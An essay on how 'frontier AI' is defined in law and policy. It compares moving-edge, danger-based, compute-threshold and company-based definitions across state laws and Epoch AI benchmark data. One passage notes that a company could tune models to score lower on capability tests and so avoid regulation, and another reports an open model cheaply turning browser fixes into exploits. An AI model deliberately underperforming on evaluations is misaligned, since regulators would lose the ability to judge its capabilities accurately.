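A company can gain from regulation if its rivals find the rules harder to afford, or if the rules cover only models it has not yet released. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the second point in July 2023, when he dismissed "frontier model" as an "undefinable moving-target term" that shielded existing models from regulation and attention. He was right that none of the July definitions covered a model already on the market, though the white paper proposed that developers assess the next generation before releasing it.

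The authors' company affiliations are a reason to examine the proposal closely, but they do not show that companies controlled it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed audits, fines, bans on release and the deletion of dangerous models, all of which would have applied to companies that employed some of the co-authors. A company job did not determine an author's views either. Sara Hooker, a co-author who worked at Cohere For AI, became one of the best-known critics of compute thresholds.

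Anderljung and colleagues warned in their paper of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. To prevent it, they suggested that regulators consult independent experts, rotate their staff, and make officials wait before taking jobs with the companies they had supervised. They also wanted academics and civil society groups to give detailed advice before any government began implementing the proposals.

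Most of these remedies apply to a regulator that already exists. The definition came first, and even an independent regulator could enforce the wrong boundary if it inherited a definition written partly by company staff. The complaint that the Bletchley summit was closed mattered because the summit was a chance for outsiders to question the category before it reached any statute. The letter's signatories thought they had missed that chance. The UK government did include some critics of the frontier approach, among them Hooker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, on the panel that reviewed its discussion paper. The paper has sections on societal harms and on the concentration of market power.

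### Licences and open models

Licensing drew the sharpest criticism. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended it to a Senate committee in May 2023, many people suspected that he wanted protection from competitors. Others supported the idea too. In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who wanted a licensing system and thought the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. They also cite an American poll from that April in which 70% of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance.

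Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. A licence can only keep a dangerous ability scarce if few people can build the model, and they thought that the spread of knowledge and the falling cost of training would soon put it within reach of many. Even a single leaked or unlicensed model would defeat the policy. Licensing would also leave society dependent on a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model could affect many products at once. They preferred to strengthen the targets of attacks, for example by improving email phishing filters, because such defences work whichever model the attacker uses.

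Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, which supports the first part of this argument. But licensing could still be worthwhile if it gave people two or three years to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. Anderljung and colleagues also recommended such defences, including having companies that make DNA screen their orders. The main disagreement is about how long the delay would be and how much power over AI a government would have to hand out to get it.

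Jeremy Howard was more worried about the concentration of power. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which offers free courses in machine learning, and Anderljung and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper. Within days he replied to it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), comparing a foundation model to a computer or a printing press. Nobody can certify that a printing press will never print anything harmful, he argued, because the harm depends on what the owner prints. A developer who had to guarantee a model's safety could therefore only restrict access to it. The public would get limited products, while companies, governments and anyone able to steal the weights would have the full model. If AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe, Howard argued, this would concentrate power to a dangerous degree. He wanted laws to regulate how people use AI and to let them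 develop it without permission.

According to AI Frontiers' *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Howard stands out among the critics for taking the potential power of advanced AI seriously, and people in the AI safety movement increasingly count the concentration of power among the serious risks. His argument is less convincing about weapons. Making a nerve agent is already illegal, but that law doesn't cover a developer whose model taught someone to make one, and prosecuting the poisoner afterwards is a poor remedy for a mass killing.

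Anderljung and colleagues had conceded that licences could centralise power, and suggested that governments support wide access to low-risk models and act against companies that abused their dominance. They also defended the category as narrow. A university or start-up that cannot spend $100 million on a training run would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and could publish its models as before. This answers the complaint that frontier rules would drive out small developers, at least until costs fall. It doesn't address Howard's concern about who would have access to the *best* models, or the objections of a company like Meta, which could afford very large training runs and wanted to publish the weights.

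The narrow category that protects small developers also causes the gap that Strait and the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, says that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models, while a narrow one lets risky models escape regulation. A legislature that widened the category to include biased or carelessly built systems would put more of the burden on small firms. Separate rules for particular uses, such as hiring, would avoid this, and both Howard and the Bletchley critics could have supported them.

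### Who backed the laws, and whom they burden

Most large AI companies opposed the first serious bill that used the category, California's SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if they wanted to use the category against rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against the bill in 2024, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for amendments, received many of them and then told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill.

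SB 53, a lighter bill, divided the industry less evenly. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, while trade groups including the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress still opposed it. That November, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it and called for a federal law.

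None of the three state laws requires a licence or forbids companies from publishing a model's weights. The heaviest duties fall on developers with high revenue. Smaller companies face lighter duties, which are unlikely to keep anyone out of a market where the training run alone costs over $100 million. The prediction that frontier rules would shut out rivals and open models has not come true so far.

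A milder kind of industry influence is easier to see. The bill that the largest companies fought never became law, and the laws they could accept mostly require things they had already promised to do. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, as sixteen companies had agreed to do at Seoul. Writing these promises into law still matters, because a state can fine a company for breaking them, and Illinois also requires an independent audit. Companies are still pressing for a single federal rulebook, and their lobbying will have achieved much more if Congress passes one that overrides state laws.

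### The word "frontier"

In *The harms of terminology*, Gina Helfrich (2024) argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because "frontier" evokes ideas of conquest and progress and suggests that the danger lies only at the leading edge.

Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) supports the historical part of her argument. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner put the frontier at the center of American history, which he described as largely the history of "the colonization of the Great West". According to the essay, Americans did not generally acknowledge how disastrous that expansion was until the past thirty years or so. The essay compares the race between AI companies to the competition among seventeenth-century states and trading companies to divide up the world. On this view, a company that talks of pushing the frontier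 presents its own expansion as everybody's progress and leaves out the people already living on the land.

It is hard to tell how much the word's associations matter in practice. Legislators in California and New York defined a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it, and a court applying that definition will not need to consider Turner's frontier thesis. The word may have had more influence earlier, when officials were choosing a subject for a summit and its admiring tone made it easier for companies to accept regulation under that name. No study has measured this. Replacing "frontier AI" with "highly capable general-purpose AI", as the British government did in 2024, would remove the colonial association but would not solve any of the problems of scope.

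Her claim that the word misplaces the danger is much better supported. Even *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people worried about extreme risks, warns that models behind the frontier can also pose such risks. Anthropic applies its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons to Haiku 5.5, which it describes as not at the frontier. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a May 2026 memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, concludes that regulation has to manage the risks of both frontier and non-frontier AI. The biased hiring and benefits systems that the critics of Bletchley had in mind were never near the frontier in any sense.

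Helfrich has not persuaded many people to stop using the term. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, a journal article on how developers should check their own risk management, adopts the "match or exceed" definition and mentions her criticism in one sentence. By July 2026, three American states had used the term in their laws.

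## The definitions applied to the same cases

A harmful model may fall outside the category, depending on which definition a legislature adopts. After their 2023 workshops, Toner and Fist wrote that some people used "frontier AI" to mean models at or beyond the cutting edge, while others meant any model above a certain level of risk. Under the first definition, a model stops being frontier AI when rivals overtake it, but under the second it can remain frontier AI indefinitely if the risk level is fixed.

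Toner and Fist thought the moving edge better fitted the everyday sense of "frontier", and noted that it could be "thin" or "thicker". A thin frontier contains only models whose capabilities or scale are unprecedented. A thicker one also moves, but includes some models behind the leaders. The White House clause and the Frontier Model Forum's founding statement describe a thin frontier. The British wording, "match or exceed", makes it slightly thicker, and the Frontier Model Forum's later twelve-month rule makes it much thicker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside inspection of AI companies, sets a similar limit, covering models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on broad benchmarks.

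The white paper's danger-based definition sets a fixed level of risk. The American compute threshold originally covered only models beyond the existing frontier, but it has since become a fixed level. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, the most capable models had used no more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when officials and legislators chose 10²⁶. A model above that threshold would have been unprecedented. Several companies have now trained such models, and the threshold has not changed.

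Toner and Fist conceded that a risk-based definition was appealing, since risk is the reason for regulating these models. They still preferred a definition that moves with the most advanced models, because they were most concerned about uncertainty over how increasingly advanced general models would develop, and they wanted governments to learn about such models early. They suggested a registry, an idea from a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Under this proposal, nobody could legally sell, buy or use a frontier model until its developer had registered it, much as a corporation registers in the states where it does business. The developer would report the model's training compute, data, design and test results, and the developer's own safety and security practices. Toner and Fist thought a government could start on this at once, but that mandatory danger tests and licences would have to wait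 because good practice was still immature and agencies lacked expertise.

The best way to define the frontier depends on the duty attached to it. A moving edge suits reporting, because once a developer has reported what it knows about a model, the public loses little when the model falls behind and leaves the category. A fixed level of risk suits duties to guard the weights or watch for misuse, because a model needs that protection just as much after a rival overtakes it. The three state laws use one number for both kinds of duty.

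### The tests of a good legal definition

Anderljung and colleagues took most of their tests for a legal definition from earlier legal scholarship, including those for precision, flexibility, ease of use and a close fit with the law's purpose. They added the *ex ante* test themselves.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains why these tests conflict. A legislature usually wants to reduce risk, but risk is very hard to measure, so it may regulate capabilities instead. Capabilities are easier to measure, but only after a developer has trained the model, so the legislature may use compute instead. Each substitution makes the definition easier to apply in advance but less closely tied to the harm. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people have a reason to target it.

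### Six cases

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of frontier AI and describes three kinds in use, based on relative capability, capability combined with risk, and compute. The table adds the stricter relative-capability definition of July 2023, which required a model to surpass every existing model, and applies each definition to the same six cases.

| Case | Could be dangerous (white paper) | Beyond existing models (White House and Forum, July 2023) | Matches or exceeds the best (British government) | More than 10²⁶ operations (US states) |
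|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's exact equal of GPT-4 in August 2023 | Probably not: there was no evidence of severe danger in models of that strength | No: it equals GPT-4 without surpassing it | Yes | No, unless its developer used about five times GPT-4's estimated compute |
| An image generator better than DALL-E 2 | Probably not: there is little reason to expect severe harm | Yes for the White House, which listed DALL-E 2; no for the Forum, which required many kinds of task | No: it is not general-purpose | Very unlikely: it would need too little compute, and the laws require generality of output |
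| GPT-4 itself today | Probably not, unless new tools or training add dangerous abilities | No, and it was already out of scope in July 2023 | No: it was among the best in 2023 but is now far behind | No: its estimated total is 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| A narrow model that designs pathogens | No: it is not a foundation model | No for the Forum, and probably not for the White House | No under the summit briefing; possibly yes under the Bletchley Declaration | No: it is not a foundation model |
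| A leading model trained with less compute than its predecessor | Yes, if regulators presume that each new leading model could be dangerous | Yes, until its release | Yes | Only if the smaller run still passes 10²⁶ |
| An open model that someone else trains further | Yes, if the extra training gives good reason to expect severe harm | Only if it surpasses every existing model | Only if it catches up with the best | Yes if the total passes 10²⁶, though the second developer may have no duties |

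All four definitions exclude GPT-4 today, which seems right because many free models are now stronger. The European threshold includes it, because its estimated compute is twice 10²⁵. However, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a European provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones, and a provider of GPT-4 could easily do so.

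Whether an image generator meets the danger-based definition depends partly on whether it is a foundation model. The definition that Anderljung and colleagues quote from the Stanford group names DALL-E as an example of one. But they describe models that generate only music as narrow, and it is hard to see why pictures should be broader than music. If an image generator is a foundation model, the danger-based definition excludes it only because it seems unlikely to cause severe harm, and someone who took the white paper's disinformation example seriously might dispute that.

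The definitions handle the pathogen model worst. It is probably the most dangerous item in the table, but only a disputed reading of the Bletchley Declaration would include it. The white paper deliberately excluded such models and left them to other laws. Toner and Fist treated their inclusion as an open question, observing that an advanced successor to AlphaFold could pose serious risks while having little in common with the models people usually discuss.

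Definitions based on comparison describe a model, but a law has to impose duties on a person. This leaves a gap when someone trains an open model further. Suppose a small firm downloads a strong open model, adds a modest amount of training and matches the leading models. Under the British wording, the firm has developed frontier AI, although another company did most of the work and paid most of the cost. California defines the developer instead, and the firm may fall outside that definition because it used too little compute itself.

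### Seven weeks at the top

Results in the comparative columns depend on how often the best model changes. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 new leaders from then through June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

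This rate of change makes the thin frontier very hard to use. If "existing models" means those on the market at the time, a model that surpasses all its rivals when two months of outside testing begin could fall out of scope before the testing ends. The definition would also exclude nearly everything else on sale, including models that trail the leader only slightly. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 on its release in June 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, already on the market, scored 161.29. On this index, the White House clause would have required a safety report for GPT-5.5 Pro but not for Fable 5.

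A difference of 0.29 points is meaningless here because the confidence interval for each score is more than 11 points wide, and Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds data. Its figures from May put GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.35, nearly two points lower. Epoch AI says several of the 17 leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the jumps between leaders have become smaller, which will make such near-ties more common.

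"Match or exceed" works better, since it covers both models, but it needs a rule for what counts as a match. A regulator could use Epoch AI's method for comparing open-weight models (those that anyone can download) with closed ones. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results, recalculates the scores, and treats an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. By that generous rule, the best open models trailed the closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The choice between these rules could therefore change the date on which a model became frontier AI by about two months.

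### What the gap between open and closed models changes

The four-month delay amounted to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A leading open model would therefore usually fail the British test on its release day. It would easily pass the Frontier Model Forum's membership test, which compares it only with models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months.

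The Forum's test now admits many models. At the end of June 2026, a model had to beat everything widely deployed by June 2025. The best of those earlier models on the index was OpenAI's o3-pro, which GPT-5 overtook in August 2025 with a score of 150. In Epoch AI's data, more than 20 models had scored above 150 by the end of June 2026, counting variants such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro separately. They came from seven companies, three of them Chinese. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that its own similar rule could cover very few systems if progress slows, because last year's best models would be nearly as good as this year's. The size of the category would therefore depend on how fast the whole field progresses, which is not necessarily related to how dangerous any model is.

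Still, a thick frontier has the advantage of including models a few months behind the leaders, which can do real damage. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as a leading closed model from February on short hacking tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, which trailed by six to seven months in hacking ability. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes, which were public before users received the update, into working attacks. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to make and needed a single click from the victim.

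Under the danger-based definition, the delay is the time defenders have to prepare. Safeguards on a leading closed model protect people from a dangerous ability for perhaps half a year, until an open model such as GLM-5.3 has it too. Z.ai cannot recall copies of GLM-5.3, so after that people depend on better defences or on rules for the open model. The danger-based definition would cover GLM-5.3 if a regulator judged the harm severe enough, but the British definition probably would not, because the model does not match the best.

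The gap in general ability between open and closed models may be wider than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading closed companies also sometimes keep their best models to themselves, so comparisons of released models can leave out the most advanced one.

### A better model from a smaller training run

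One row of the table is based on GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, than on post-training, which refines the resulting model. New post-training methods that teach models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

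In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training at $2 million. OpenAI used the new methods on a smaller model because, with rivals pressing it, it lacked the time and the computing power for experiments to use them on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

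Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks the figure as speculative. The true total would have to be about 50% higher to pass California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 would have passed Europe's threshold but would not have been a frontier model under California's definition, even though it ranked first on Epoch AI's index for 61 days.

Compute also ranks some other models in the wrong order. These estimates come from Epoch AI, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are its least certain kind:

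| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 | No | No, by a small margin |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched GPT-5's score eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. Third Way counted DeepSeek V4 among the seven frontier models of May 2026, but it would not qualify as one under any American state law.

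This mismatch may not last. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to run out of easy gains from post-training, and predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, governments have lost some of an earlier advantage. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how pre-training used so much hardware and energy that regulators could see who was doing it and roughly predict the result. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier-level model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or have the finished model use much more compute on each answer. The last adds nothing to training compute, and no current threshold counts it.

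### Compute first, capability tests afterwards

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before the state passed SB 53, advised against using training compute alone but said it might still be the most attractive measure of its kind. *Beyond Training* likewise keeps compute as "a useful pre-screen". Under a combined definition, a developer would count operations before training to learn whether the rules might apply, and capability tests after training would determine whether they did. Grok 4's developer, for example, would have had to test its model and might then have shown that it needed no further restrictions.

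The best argument against this arrangement is that nobody tests the models that the filter misses. A filter at 10²⁶ would have missed GPT-5, and lowering it to 10²⁵ would catch GPT-5 but not DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lower filter might add less burden than it seems, though. Third Way cites projections of 239 models above 10²⁶ by 2030 and 357 above 10²⁵, so it would cover only about 50% more models. If developers of those models only had to file test results, the added burden would be reasonable.

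A legislature could instead add a capability test to cover models that the compute threshold misses. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 that did this. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. GPT-5 might well have qualified under the capability test, which would have covered more models as algorithms improved. Opponents said the bill would stifle innovation, and legislators replaced the test with the $100 million cost condition, which could only narrow the law.

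Under the abandoned test, developers in 2024 had no known example of the performance they were supposed to match, because the first model that Epoch AI places above 10²⁶ operations came out in February 2025. The test also fixed the standard permanently at 2024's level, so it would soon have covered cheap models from small firms.

Maldonado and Third Way would both solve this with a definition based on capabilities, which the federal government could keep up to date. Maldonado wants Congress to assign the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, in consultation with industry. Such a definition would match the law's purpose more closely than any number of operations. Its main weakness is that it fails the *ex ante* test. Companies can also tune their models for known tests. Open developers appear to do this to score well on public benchmarks, and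 a company that wanted to avoid regulation could do it to score lower.

American courts might also overturn the agency's decisions. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be small. They lost because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024. If the agency had to decide how close a model must be to "match" the best, it could face the same kind of lawsuit with much less protection. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* advises Congress to state explicitly that the agency may write and update the definition.

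The same paper describes a definition based on how well regulators understand a model. The Toxic Substances Control Act works this way for chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance missing from it counts as new and needs review. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would leave the frontier category once officials understood it. This fits Toner and Fist's aim of learning about the unknown better than any threshold does. But officials would need a procedure for deciding when they understood a model. They could also have good reason to restrict GLM-5.3 even if they knew exactly how it writes attacks on Firefox, because understanding a model does not make it harmless.

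### Rules for companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

GPT-5 is a good example in favour of a rule based on company spending. Its final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total computing for research and training was growing. Epoch AI, using press projections, puts that spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A company rule would have covered OpenAI throughout, while a rule based on each model's compute would probably have excluded GPT-5, its best product. A company rule would also cover small models that imitate large ones and models that a company uses only internally, and nobody would have to decide whether "match" means a gap of one point or eight.

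Under the state laws, a developer's revenue determines how heavy its duties are, but the compute count still determines which new models the public learns about.

The strongest objection is that a dangerous model may come from a small company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes this point about DeepSeek, and warns that thresholds based on a developer's general properties may miss "key players". It particularly criticizes customary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works. Revenue, which the state laws use, is one such measure. Spending on AI research would be a better one, though it would still miss a small firm that downloads a strong model and improves it. A regulator could cover such firms if it had the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission does, but it would still need to define a dangerous or leading model.

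Neither a company rule nor a general capability test would reliably cover the pathogen model. A small laboratory could build it, and as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, a system trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous even if it scores poorly on general benchmarks. To cover such models, Biden's executive order set a separate, much lower compute threshold for those trained mainly on biological sequences, but the state laws have no equivalent. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought governments would probably need to manage the risks from leading models, from older models above a certain level of risk and from narrow models, and that a single regulatory structure might not cover them all.
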